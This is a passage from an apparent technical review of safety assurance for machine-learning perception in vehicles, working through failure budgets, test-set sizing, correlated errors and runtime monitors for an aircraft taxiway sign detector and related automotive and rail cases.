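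Developers can correct for this by weighting each run by the probability of its conditions in the disturbance model divided by their probability in the search. The weight for low sun is 0.02, which gives a failure rate of 2 per cent. But the search never tried blurred images, so the corrected rate leaves them out. Seven of an approach's twelve images can be blurred in 792 ways, and together these cases would add about 5 failures in 100,000. That is much less than 2 per cent, but it could be most of the remaining risk once the developers had dealt with low sun. The weights also depend on the accuracy of the disturbance model. If low sun really affects 10 per cent of approaches, the corrected rate is five times too low.

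Error slices have a similar limitation. The 70 per cent recall in the example applies to the images the developers collected. If they sought out signs with vehicles behind them, the slice's 3 per cent share of the data would overstate how often pilots meet that situation.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) that scenario-based testing still lacks a sound basis for deciding when to stop and estimating how much risk remains. Some methods do combine a search with a statistical estimate of the failure rate, including one described in *From Research to Practice* (2026). It learns from real data how often traffic situations occur, then searches for rarer and more dangerous ones. Engineers who already used similar methods told the researchers that the large number of variables was a key limitation.

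Finding no failures is also weak evidence of safety. In Sitorus and colleagues' description, a system is deemed safe if a limited search finds no failure, but this depends heavily on how good the search is. When Warner and colleagues changed the learning rate of adaptive stress testing (AST) from 0.0003 to 0.001, the share of runs ending in a collision fell from 96 to 3 per cent, although the truck and planner were unchanged.

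## From a safety objective to a permitted model error rate

A search can show developers which conditions defeat the sign detector, but the fault tree requires a figure for how often the system will fail. Pai starts with the highest failure probability that the fault tree allows and works out how many images the detector may get wrong. The arithmetic is simple, but it depends heavily on the assumption that missing the sign in one image doesn't make a miss in the next image more likely.

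### A budget for each sign

The fault tree allows the ML constituent 4 missed-sign failures in 10,000 flights. An average flight lasts four hours, so this is 1 in 10,000 per flight hour, a tenth of the limit for a minor hazard. The rest of the limit is left for the tree's other causes, such as hardware failures. Pai considers this allocation conservative because the system has only one channel, so a fault anywhere in it can prevent the alert.

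An aircraft passes two "No Entry" signs on an average flight, so the probability of missing each one may be at most 2 in 10,000. Pai calls this a limit per taxi operation, but dividing the per-flight limit by two makes sense only if the result applies to each sign. The distinction matters at a large airport because a route with ten signs would reduce the limit for each to 4 in 100,000.

### Six detections in twelve images

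Post-processing confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six of twelve images, so seven misses cause a failure. Let p be the probability that the detector misses the sign in one image. If the misses are independent, a particular pattern with m misses has a probability of pᵐ(1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ. Multiplying by C(12, m), the number of patterns with m misses, and adding up all the cases that cause a failure gives the binomial formula:

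P(failure) = Σ C(12, m) · pᵐ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, for m = 7 to 12

With a miss rate of 0.1, the terms are:

| Misses in twelve images | Number of patterns | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 | 0.0000468 |
| 8 | 495 | 0.0000032 |
| 9 to 12 | 299 | 0.0000002 |
| Total | 1,586 | 0.0000502 |

A detector that misses one image in ten would therefore miss about one sign in 20,000, which is a quarter of the permitted failure probability. The failure probability reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 at a miss rate of about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 and keeps the difference as a margin.

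He also limits the share of images missed in any one group of twelve. He sets the limit at 0.187 by adding one standard deviation, about 1.04, to the average number of misses, 1.2, and dividing by twelve. This limit is hard to reconcile with the rest. It allows at most two misses per group, but a detector with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would have three or more in about 11 per cent of groups. Post-processing would still confirm the sign in nearly all of those groups.

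### How many test images

Developers then have to show that the detector meets the limit. Pai uses the *zero-one loss*, which scores a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0. The *generalisation error* is the average loss in use, which with this loss equals the model's probability of failure as defined earlier.

Nobody can measure the generalisation error exactly, so developers estimate it from a test set. Pai requires a generalisation error of at most 0.124 and a measured miss rate of at most 0.1, equivalent to a recall of at least 0.9. The gap of 0.024 allows for an unusually easy test set. He uses only half of this gap, 0.012, as the tolerance.

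Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than a tolerance ε:

P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of independent test images. If δ is the highest acceptable value for the right-hand side, the developers need

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.012, this is 7.601 / 0.000288, or 26,393 images after rounding up.

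Pai sets δ to roughly the same value as the safety objective, but the objective limits how often the constituent misses a sign, while δ limits the chance that the test set is misleading. The choice of δ has little effect on the number of images needed. Reducing it to 0.0001 would raise that number only to about 34,400, whereas halving the tolerance instead would quadruple the original number to about 105,600.

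Hoeffding's inequality is also pessimistic here because it has to hold for any miss rate, including 50 per cent, where results vary most from one test set to another. For a miss rate near 10 per cent, the normal approximation to the binomial gives about 6,800 images. Pai accepts such alternatives if their assumptions hold.

### Why the test images must be new to the model

The inequality applies to a model that the developers fixed before seeing the data. It isn't valid for the training set, because training fitted the model to those images.

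Suppose 1,000 detectors each guess "sign" or "no sign" at random for ten images. The chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 62 per cent. Anyone who picked that detector and quoted its score would report no errors, although its true error rate is 50 per cent.

The standard correction is the *union bound*, which multiplies the right-hand side of the inequality by the number of models the developers could have chosen. If they pick the best of 100 versions by test-set score, they need about 42,400 images instead of 26,393. For the training set, the correction has to count every network the procedure could have produced. A small network with a million 32-bit weights has so many possible settings that the bound requires about 77 billion images.

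Pai suggests using his procedure to size both the training set and the test set. As written, it works only for the test set, because his inequality has no term for the number of models, although he names the union bound. Kaindl and Kramer give the general form for training data, in which the true error is at most the measured error plus a term that depends on the whole set of candidate models. Pai's calculation therefore suits the test of the trained model that EASA expects under LM-09, but a training-data bound for LM-04 would need the extra term.

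### Whether misses are independent

The twelve images span about 1.2 seconds and show nearly the same scene. Pai defends the independence assumption mainly by saying that he uses it only to set requirements, not to verify them.

He also argues that random misses lie between the best case, a detector that is always right, and the worst case, one that is always wrong. He concludes that requirements based on random misses are the minimum needed, and that any detector verified to meet them will meet the safety objective.

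This second argument doesn't work, because a detector between the extremes may still not meet the objective. A detector with a miss rate of 0.1 averages 1.2 misses per approach. If the misses are spread evenly, no approach has more than two and the detector never fails. If they come in groups of seven, it fails on 1.2 / 7, or 17 per cent, of approaches. The binomial formula gives 0.005 per cent, which is very close to the favourable end of that range.

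The same reasoning gives a miss rate that would be safe however the misses cluster. It is 7/12 of the budget for each sign, or about one image in 8,600. The table compares this with the binomial limit and shows what would happen if the budget shrank a hundredfold with each stricter severity class.

| Severity | Budget for each sign | Permitted miss rate if misses are independent | Permitted miss rate however misses cluster |
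|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 in 10,000 | 12.4% | 0.012% |
| Major | 2 in 1 million | 6.1% | 0.00012% |
| Hazardous | 2 in 100 million | 3.1% | 0.0000012% |
| Catastrophic | 2 in 10 billion | 1.6% | 0.000000012% |

Even for a minor hazard, assuming independence raises the permitted miss rate by a factor of about a thousand. In the bottom row, a detector that misses 1.6 per cent of images would be good enough for a function whose failure destroys the aircraft, which isn't believable for a single camera looking at a single scene.

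Pai's first argument is better. His list requires the whole constituent to miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, and a constituent that meets this requirement is acceptable however its misses cluster. The image-level figure of 0.1 is then only a design target. Developers can use it to reject a poor detector early, but an assessor shouldn't accept it as evidence that the objective has been met.

The two requirements can be far apart, as a hypothetical example (not from Pai's paper) shows. Suppose glare makes the detector miss all twelve images on 1 approach in 1,000, and on all other approaches it misses each image independently with a probability of 10 per cent.

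- The average miss rate is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.1, or 10.09 per cent.
- The probability of missing a sign is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00005, or about 1.05 in 1,000.

The constituent fails more than five times as often as the objective allows, but the average miss rate has risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A test with a tolerance of 1.2 points can't reliably detect such a small change. Improving the detector in ordinary light wouldn't solve the problem, because glare alone would still cause five times the permitted number of failures.

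### Testing whole approaches

Developers could avoid the assumption by counting each approach to a sign as one trial. If the constituent fails on exactly 2 approaches in 10,000, the probability of n approaches without a failure is 0.9998ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent at n = 14,978. About 15,000 independent approaches without a failure, or 7,500 flights at two signs per flight, would therefore show with 95 per cent confidence that the constituent meets the objective.

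This test would almost certainly expose the glare problem, since the detector in the example would fail about 16 times. But it would also reject many good detectors. A detector with independent misses and a miss rate of 0.1 fails a quarter as often as the objective allows, yet has only a 47 per cent chance of completing 15,000 approaches without a failure. If the developers allow one failure, they need about 23,700 approaches for the same confidence.

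The image-level test may not save much effort. Its 26,393 images have to be independent, and twelve images from one approach might provide little more evidence than a single image. If every image had to come from a separate approach, the developers would need 26,393 approaches. A direct test with the same 99.9 per cent confidence would take about 34,500 approaches and would measure the per-approach failure rate used in the fault tree.

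Recorded video makes direct testing more practical because developers can replay the same approaches through a retrained detector. They must not use those recordings to train the detector or choose between versions. The recordings must also cover different airports, seasons and times of day, because even thousands of approaches to one sign on one sunny afternoon would provide very little evidence of how the detector performs in glare at dusk.

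Stricter objectives soon require an impractical amount of testing. Showing that a major hazard stays within a budget of 2 in a million for each sign would take about 1.5 million approaches without a failure. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) cites an estimate that confirming a misclassification probability of 10⁻¹² would take about 10¹³ images.

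For a network that looks for obstacles on railway tracks, they propose instead dividing obstacle images into classes, each made up of images that the network treats alike, and then drawing random images until every class has appeared. They calculate the number of draws using the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone has to buy to complete a set of cards. To check for an unknown class that the network misses, they calculate how many draws it would take for such a class to appear too.

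This gives a clear rule for when to stop, but it still requires large samples. If the unknown class makes up 1 in 10,000 obstacles, testers need about 30,000 random draws for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, however well they have sorted the others. The method also needs a database in which rare obstacles are as common as they are on real tracks.

### What changed after the 2024 assessment

Dmitriev and colleagues had set a looser requirement for the same braking system. According to Pai, they allowed a miss rate of up to 0.19 and confirmed a sign after five detections. They used the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events and sets no upper limit on the number of misses, although twelve images allow at most twelve. They acknowledged that the binomial distribution would be more precise.

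Under Pai's formula, a miss rate of 0.19 with five required detections gives a failure probability of about 4 in 10,000, twice the budget. For twelve images, a miss rate of 0.1 and seven misses, the Poisson distribution gives a failure probability about five times higher than the binomial. The Poisson would therefore normally lead to a stricter requirement, so the choice of distribution alone doesn't explain the excess. Pai says the original choices were weakly justified.

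Pai's correction to the fault tree counts a missing alert as a malfunction. He kept the original probability budgets so that the two assessments could be compared. A missed sign and a false confirmation are now two forms of the same basic event and share its limit of 2 in 10,000, but Pai allocates the entire limit to missed signs.

Dividing the budget equally would lower the permitted miss rate only from 12.4 to 11.1 per cent, so the requirement of 10 per cent would still be strict enough. The bigger problem is that no requirement uses the other half of the budget.

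### False alarms

All ten of Pai's requirements concern situations where a sign is present. A detector that labelled every image "sign" would meet them all, because it would never miss a sign. Pai leaves false alarms to future work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic. He suggests including them with a multinomial model, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes.

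False alarms may need a stricter limit per image than misses do, because an aircraft passes two signs on a flight but spends most of its taxi time with none in view. Suppose it taxis for ten minutes and the detector processes ten images a second. That makes 6,000 images, or 500 separate groups of twelve. If false alarms also had a budget of 2 in 10,000 per taxi and were independent from image to image, the limits would be:

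| Detections needed to confirm | Permitted miss rate when there is a sign | Permitted false-detection rate when there isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| 6 | 12.4% | 2.8% |
| 7 | 8.3% | 4.8% |

Requiring fewer detections makes the system more tolerant of misses but less tolerant of false detections, so developers have to consider both errors when choosing the threshold. Pai considers thresholds from five to seven but has no false-alarm limit to guide the choice. At a threshold of six, a detector with a false-detection rate of 10 per cent, the same as its permitted miss rate, would give a false alert on about one taxi in four.

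These limits have the same weakness as the miss rate. A red fuel truck may stay in view for several seconds and look like a sign in every image. Testers would need to count false alerts over whole taxi runs, including runs past red vehicles and reflective buildings.

### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

A single miss rate mixes conditions where misses are scattered with conditions where they persist. Developers can separate them and add up the results:

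P(failure) = Σ P(condition) · P(failure in that condition)

In the glare example, assessors could give half the budget, 1 failure in 10,000 approaches, to glare. Because glare occurs on 1 approach in 1,000, the constituent may then fail on up to a tenth of glare approaches. Testing 29 glare approaches without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets this limit. A random sample of 15,000 approaches would contain only about 15 with glare, so testing deliberately in glare requires far fewer approaches.

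Showing directly that failures in ordinary conditions stay within the other half would still take about 30,000 approaches without a failure. The binomial formula is more useful here. If recorded sequences show that misses in ordinary light are scattered, the formula gives 5 failures in 100,000 approaches for a miss rate of 0.1, which is within that half. The calculation can't account for a persistent problem that nobody has identified, so some random testing is still necessary.

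Salay and colleagues do a similar calculation for a car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. A laser-based detector processes ten frames a second, and a tracker retains detected objects between frames. The tracker drops the stopped car after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames, and in the worst case a crash becomes unavoidable if braking stops for five more frames. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses this case but treats a miss as hazardous only if the stopped car is inside a defined region of the image.

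Salay and colleagues expected more misses in crowded scenes, so they calculated those separately:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate, with 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Upper limit on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
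| Contribution to the total | 0.0000112 | 0.0000886 |

The total calculated risk is about 1 in 10,000 approaches, and crowded scenes contribute 89 per cent of it, even though the detector missed fewer cars in those scenes. Their contribution is large because the test included only 67 frames of crowded scenes, which makes the upper limit on the miss rate much higher. Testing more crowded scenes would probably be the easiest way to lower the calculated risk, and it wouldn't require changing the detector.

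The last step multiplies this total by how often the situation occurs, which gives a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At ten frames a second, this allows about one crash in every 125 hours of driving. An assessor who mistook the figure for an hourly rate would understate the calculated crash rate by a factor of 36,000. The true rate should be much lower than the calculated one, since Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every intersection and count every approach with 14 misses as a crash.

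The calculation assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues consider this reasonable for typical cars but not for unusual ones, which the detector may miss in every frame. They make a similar distinction for errors in a car's measured position. Rain may disturb each frame separately, while a reflective surface causes the same error throughout the approach. They suggest a different formula for each case, which is better than applying one binomial to everything.

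Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use the same kind of weighting for data collected in service. They divide the ODD into situations, such as "rain, low wind, night", and keep a separate record of successes and failures for each. Their method also records how much uncertainty remains in each situation:

uncertainty = W / (number of observations + W)

W is usually the number of possible outcomes, which is 2 for success and failure. Suppose a detector has succeeded on 998 approaches in clear weather and 3 in glare. The uncertainty is 0.002 for clear weather and 0.4 for glare. Combining the two records into one with 1,001 successes would hide the high uncertainty for glare.

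Herd and colleagues assume a roughly constant probability of failure within each situation. Testers would therefore have to count a glare-affected approach with twelve images as one observation. Counting each image separately would make the evidence look twelve times larger than it is.

Separate figures also make it easier to respond when conditions change. If a new timetable raises the share of approaches with glare from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the failure probability rises to about 1 in 100, fifty times the objective. Developers who have measured the failure rate in glare can calculate the new probability immediately. Salay and colleagues suggest estimating how often such conditions occur from weather records and, for unusual cars, from sales statistics.

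### Derivations for lanes and railways

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets limits on both misses and false detections for a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway. The safety objective is that the car leaves the safe part of the road less than once in 100 million hours. This means the error in the car's estimated position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames.

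From these limits they derive the lane detector's requirements: a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995. Precision is the share of reported lane markings that are real. The stricter limit on false markings makes sense because the system can extrapolate from earlier markings for up to 0.94 seconds when it finds none, whereas a false marking can shift the calculated centre of the lane.

The link to the safety objective is weaker for overall accuracy. Shahbeigi and colleagues first use a model in which errors become more likely over successive frames, and conclude that at most 2.7 per cent of frames may be wrong. They then accept 11.1 per cent, citing other safeguards and validation results without figures for either. An assessor can trace the requirement back to the hazard in their table but can't check the reasons for making it four times looser.

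They are stricter about systematic failures, which they say can persist with certainty and which no accuracy figure can account for. Developers must eliminate these failures and repeat the safety process if they find any reproducible failure during validation. Under that rule, the sign detector's developers couldn't accept the glare problem just because its contribution fitted the budget.

Gleirscher and colleagues calculate an hourly rate for driverless freight trains, which may miss an obstacle at most once in 10 million hours. Each detection module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. If each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles independently, the module misses 0.04², or 0.16 per cent. They assume that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice a day, so one module would fail about 1.3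 times in 10,000 hours. (They give a figure about half as large, which doesn't match their inputs.)

One module isn't nearly good enough, so they combine three and stop the train whenever the modules disagree. The hazard rate becomes 2/24 × 0.0016³, or about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is about 300 times lower than required. The calculation leaves out unnecessary stops, which become more frequent as modules are added.

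The result also depends on six channels failing independently. If a shared cause made all six fail on 1 obstacle in 1,000, the hazard rate would be more than 800 times the limit. The main European railway standard for safety-related electronics allows engineers to use redundancy in this way only against random hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore propose certifying the trains under ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which lets them include a trained network's remaining errors in the calculation.

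## Detecting and containing failures in operation

A sign detector that meets its permitted miss rate will still miss some signs, and it may have weaknesses that no test has exposed. Developers can add safeguards that check the detector while the aircraft taxis, then warn the crew or limit what the system does. Each safeguard works against only some failures.

| Safeguard | How it works | A failure it catches | A failure it misses |
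|---|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Checks whether conditions such as sun angle are inside the ODD | Signs missed in low sun | Signs missed in front of red vehicles, if nobody listed these as a condition |
| Out-of-distribution detector | Measures how much an image differs from the training images | Signs missed because of a cracked lens | A miss in an ordinary-looking image |
| Uncertainty threshold | Rejects answers with low confidence | Doubtful answers about a distant sign | A confident wrong answer |
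| Safety cage | Limits the output with a simple rule | Automatic braking for a false sign during take-off | Automatic braking for a false sign while taxiing |
| Redundant model | Compares the answers of two models | A mistake that only one model makes | A mistake that both make |

A confident error on an ordinary-looking image gets past the first three safeguards.

### Checking the conditions and the image

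An ODD monitor needs limits that a sensor can check. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) derives these limits for a self-parking car from a fault tree. The analysis starts with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden from view, and traces it down to events such as a failed detection. It then attaches measurable conditions to each event, including light in lux, rain in centimetres per hour and visibility in metres. An assessor can therefore trace every limit in the monitor back to the hazard that justifies it.

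They also use simulated drives to adjust the limits automatically, but some of the resulting rules look wrong. For driving at more than about 57 km/h in heavy rain, one rule puts visibility of up to 2,600 metres inside the ODD and better visibility outside it. Engineers would need to review such rules before using them in a monitor.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a camera system can also check the image itself by measuring its brightness, contrast and variety of pixel values. It warns against correcting an image and then treating it as normal. If software brightens a very dark image, the result may pass the brightness check but still contain less information than a photograph taken in good light.

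An input can be inside the operational design domain (ODD) and still be unfamiliar to the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives examples for a European car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have appeared in too few training images for the model to learn it. The model may also have failed to learn a particular sign because developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. The paper classifies all three cases as out-of-distribution, but a detector that only compares images with the training set would probably miss the last one, because the sign resembles images in that set.

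One common out-of-distribution detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Developers train it to make the rebuilt image as close as possible to the original. It should do this well for familiar images and badly for unfamiliar ones, so a large difference between the two versions is a warning that the image is unfamiliar. But an unfamiliar image doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. A new terminal building might trigger the warning even though the sign detector finds the sign easily.

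Checking images one at a time can also miss a change in how often conditions occur. This is a form of *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. At airports A and B in the earlier example, every image might look familiar even though the detector fails four times as often at B. Developers can detect the shift only by comparing many images over time.

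### What a confidence score leaves out

Many classifiers give a confidence value with each answer, and developers can reject answers whose confidence is below a threshold. A higher threshold rejects more wrong answers, but also more right ones. The values are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90 per cent of answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right.

Calibration is an average, so a detector can be well calibrated overall but overconfident in some conditions. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.9, 900 in ordinary light and 100 in low sun. If 864 of the ordinary-light answers and 36 of the low-sun answers are right, the detector is perfectly calibrated overall. But it is wrong on 64 per cent of the low-sun images, and a confidence threshold of 0.8 would accept all of those errors. Developers therefore have to check calibration separately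 for each condition.

Missed objects are also hard to detect from confidence scores. Cima and colleagues show a helicopter that takes up a single pixel of a 12-megapixel image. If a program that draws boxes around aircraft draws none, it has no box to give a low confidence score. The sign detector gives an answer for every image, but high confidence in "no sign" is normal for most of a taxi run, so the same output for a missed sign would not stand out.

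### Safety cages and backup controllers

A safety cage is a simple rule in conventional software that limits the system's output regardless of the model's answer. If the developers of the sign detector restored automatic braking, a rule could block it above 30 knots so that a false detection could not stop an aircraft during take-off. The rule would work however confident the model was, and engineers could verify it with ordinary methods. But a limit on the output can't raise an alert that the model failed to trigger. It can also interfere with the right response, as Uber's limits on automatic braking did in the Tempe crash.

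More elaborate designs add a monitor and a backup controller. Cima and colleagues describe an aircraft that uses a neural network to follow the centreline while taxiing. The monitor can stop the aircraft if navigation data show that it has strayed too far, or if the network's output differs greatly from that of a conventional image-processing program. An autoencoder can also stop the aircraft if it detects unfamiliar images, but the designers don't trust it enough to rely on it for safety.

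ASTM F3269-17, a standard for drones, uses this kind of design to justify less assurance of the complex function. If developers can trust the monitor, the switch and the backup, these may be enough to keep the complex function within safe bounds. EASA did not recognise the standard as an acceptable means of compliance, and Cima and colleagues explain several problems with the approach:

- The backup needs a safe action. Stopping is usually safe on a taxiway but may not be on a runway.
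- Recognising danger can be as hard as the original task, so the monitor may be as complex as the model.
- Switching between controllers can create new hazards.
- Even a perfect monitor only detects failures, and the function may still fail too often to be useful.

They conclude that the network and its monitor together need a high assurance level, and that developers shouldn't lower it by adding a cage. Some of the contributors work for Daedalean, which builds neural networks for aircraft and has a commercial interest in regulators accepting assurance of the network itself. Their objections are still sound, though the lack of a safe action matters little for the sign detector, since its monitor only has to show the crew a message. The monitor's complexity is a serious problem, because a monitor that could recognise every missed sign would be a better sign detector than the one it was checking.

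### Why two models may fail together

Developers could install two detectors and alert the crew if either finds the sign. The benefit depends on how often both miss the same sign. If each misses a share p of signs, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the detectors always miss together.

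| Signs each detector misses | Both miss, ρ = 0 | Both miss, ρ = 0.1 | Both miss, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 in a million | 1,090 in a million | 5,050 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 101 in a million | 501 in a million |

A correlation of 0.1 makes joint failures 11 times as common as they would be if failures were independent for the weaker pair of detectors, and 101 times as common for the better pair. An assessment that multiplies two small failure probabilities can therefore badly underestimate the risk of joint failure, even when the models have little in common.

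Separately trained models probably make somewhat correlated errors, because they may share training photographs, labels and a camera, and some images are hard for any model. Cima and colleagues think that different models are likely to behave differently on out-of-distribution images, which would make disagreement a useful warning, but this is an expectation rather than a measurement. Comparing outputs also can't reveal an error when both models confidently give the same wrong answer.

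Following EASA's advice to check for uncorrelated errors requires measuring how often the actual pair of models fail together. Suppose each detector misses 200 signs in the same 20,000 recorded approaches. If the misses were independent, both detectors would miss the same sign about 2 times. If they did so 60 times, the correlation between their misses would be about 0.29. Showing that joint misses stay below 2 in 10,000 would still take about 15,000 approaches without a joint miss, as many as it would take to show the same limit for a single detector. A second detector may make the system safer, but it doesn't reduce the testing needed unless engineers have another reason to believe that the failures are independent.

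A different source of information is often a better backup. Glare doesn't affect an airport map, for example, although the map may be out of date or leave out a temporary sign.

### A fault tree for the detector and its monitor

Suppose the developers add a monitor that measures the average brightness of each image. If the image is too bright, the cockpit displays "sign alert unavailable". The crew gets neither an alert nor this warning if the detector misses the sign and the monitor fails to flag the approach. These two events go under an AND gate.

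In the earlier example with glare, the ML constituent misses 10.5 signs in 10,000 approaches, and the limit is 2. Suppose the monitor flags 90 per cent of the failures in tests with artificial glare. Multiplying 10.5 by 0.1 gives 1.05 silent failures in 10,000 approaches, which is within the limit.

This calculation is valid only if the monitor works equally well whatever made the detector fail. Separating the causes gives a different result:

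| Cause of the missed sign | Missed signs in 10,000 approaches | Share the monitor flags | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare across the whole image | 7 | 90% | 0.7 |
| Sun reflected from wet tarmac near the sign | 3 | 0% | 3 |
| Scattered misses in ordinary light | 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 |
| Total | 10.5 | | 4.2 |

Silent failures are four times as common as the multiplication suggested, and their rate is twice the limit. The reflection hides the sign but hardly changes the average brightness, so both the detector and the monitor fail. In the fault tree, the reflection belongs under an OR gate as a single event that is enough to cause a silent failure.

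Improving the monitor's performance in whole-image glare from 90 to 99 per cent would lower the total only to about 3.6. It would help more to measure brightness separately in different parts of the image, as Cima and colleagues recommend for detecting small objects. If the monitor then flagged 90 per cent of the reflections too, the total would fall to 1.5.

In the tree, false alarms contribute to a different hazard, loss of the alert. If the monitor also flagged 2 per cent of the approaches on which the detector would have found the sign, it would give about 200 needless warnings in 10,000 approaches, compared with about 6 justified ones. With two signs on each flight, about 4 per cent of flights would lose the alert needlessly, whereas the limit for a minor hazard on a four-hour flight is 0.4 per cent.

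Safety engineers could argue that losing the alert is less serious when the crew is warned than when the failure is silent, and so deserves a looser limit. They would also have to consider how crews respond after seeing the warning many times. The monitor's benefit depends on pilots looking out more carefully when a warning appears, and they may stop doing so if 97 per cent of the warnings are needless.

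### SafeML and the Bayesian network

SafeML uses statistics to check a classifier's inputs while the system is running. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) connects it to a model of the whole system's safety. The example is a simulated platoon in which autonomous vehicles closely follow a human-driven one. A neural network reads speed-limit signs, and SafeML checks whether each image resembles the training images of the sign the network reported.

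The check uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the least average amount by which the values in one set would have to move to match another. Suppose half of an image's pixels have a brightness of 40 and half have 60, while in the training images half have 50 and half have 90. Half the pixels would have to move by 10, from 40 to 50, and half by 30, from 60 to 90, so the distance is 20.

SafeML then draws many random samples for comparison and calculates a p-value, the share of samples that are at least as far from the training images as the new image is. If 5 samples in 1,000 are that far away, the p-value is 0.005. The program does this separately for red, green and blue, and applies a rule:

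unreliable = 0 if min(p_red, p_green, p_blue) > 0.01, and 1 otherwise

The formula flags an image if any one of the three colours has a p-value of 0.01 or less. The paper's explanation contradicts this by calling an image unreliable only if all three colours deviate, and by describing a deviation as a p-value above 0.01. The formula is the version to use, because it agrees with the next sentence of the explanation and with the reported results. If the colours were independent, the formula would falsely flag about 3 per cent of ordinary images, while requiring all three p-values to be that low would flag one in a million.

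The flag goes into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to those that directly influence it. Each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of those influences. Multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete situation:

P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = Π P(Vᵢ | variables that influence Vᵢ)

The program calculates the probability of each of six system states, ranging from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure", given the flag, the vehicle's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the sensor data. In the "critical ML failure" state, the vehicle stops relying on the sign reader and changes to a fallback such as a limited form of adaptive cruise control.

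| Speed compared with the limit the network reads | SafeML flag | Probability of "fully safe" | Probability of "critical ML failure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below | No | 42.5% | 4.1% |
| Below | Yes | 2.4% | 54.1% |
| Above | No | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| Above | Yes | 3.0% | 42.5% |

In one case, the sign shows 30 km/h, the network reads it as 60, and the vehicle is travelling at 40. Without the flag, the most probable state is "fully safe", although the vehicle is breaking the limit. The flag changes the most probable state to "critical ML failure", and the vehicle switches to the fallback. This is a sensible way to let doubt about a model affect the whole system, and engineers can include that doubt in the same calculation as distance and sensor faults.

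Arshadizadeh and colleagues report ten examples with SafeML and no detection or false-alarm rates, so their experiment doesn't show how well SafeML recognises errors. SafeML flagged eight of the examples, including two in which the network had read the sign correctly. The researchers call the false alarms non-disruptive, but a platoon that often switched to the fallback would lose much of its purpose. The results table lists both unflagged examples as correct readings, although the discussion treats them as errors that SafeML missed.

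The choice of test images also makes the p-values hard to interpret. A single photograph usually has a narrower range of brightness than thousands of photographs combined, so it may differ significantly from the training set even when nothing is wrong. Arshadizadeh and colleagues focused on images the network had misread. They would need to run SafeML on many correctly read images to find out whether a flag is good evidence of an error. The check also compares only how much of each colour value an image contains, so rearranging the pixels would not change the result, and a sign with an unusual shape but ordinary colours would pass.

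### Noticing new failures in service

Aviation already has a process for problems that appear after approval. Manufacturers collect and analyse reports, investigate potentially unsafe conditions and report them to the authority. The authority can then issue an airworthiness directive, which orders owners to correct the problem by a set date.

This process depends on somebody noticing the problem. A crew will report a burst tyre, but may never realise that an alert was missing if they saw the sign themselves and stopped in time. The in-service data that EASA asks for can capture failures that crews don't notice. The data should reveal trends that reduce safety margins, include near misses as well as accidents, and be detailed enough to find the root cause. Applicants also set a target, a threshold for action and an evaluation period for each metric, which safety engineers often call a safety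 performance indicator.

Suppose a fleet passes 20,000 "No Entry" signs a month, and the operator counts missed ones by comparing recorded alerts with an airport map. At the permitted rate of 2 in 10,000, the fleet would miss about 4 signs a month. If the operator investigates after 10 misses in a month, the chance of an unnecessary investigation in any month is less than 1 per cent. But if the failure rate doubled, the chance of reaching 10 misses would be only about 28 per cent each month, so the change could easily go unnoticed for several months.

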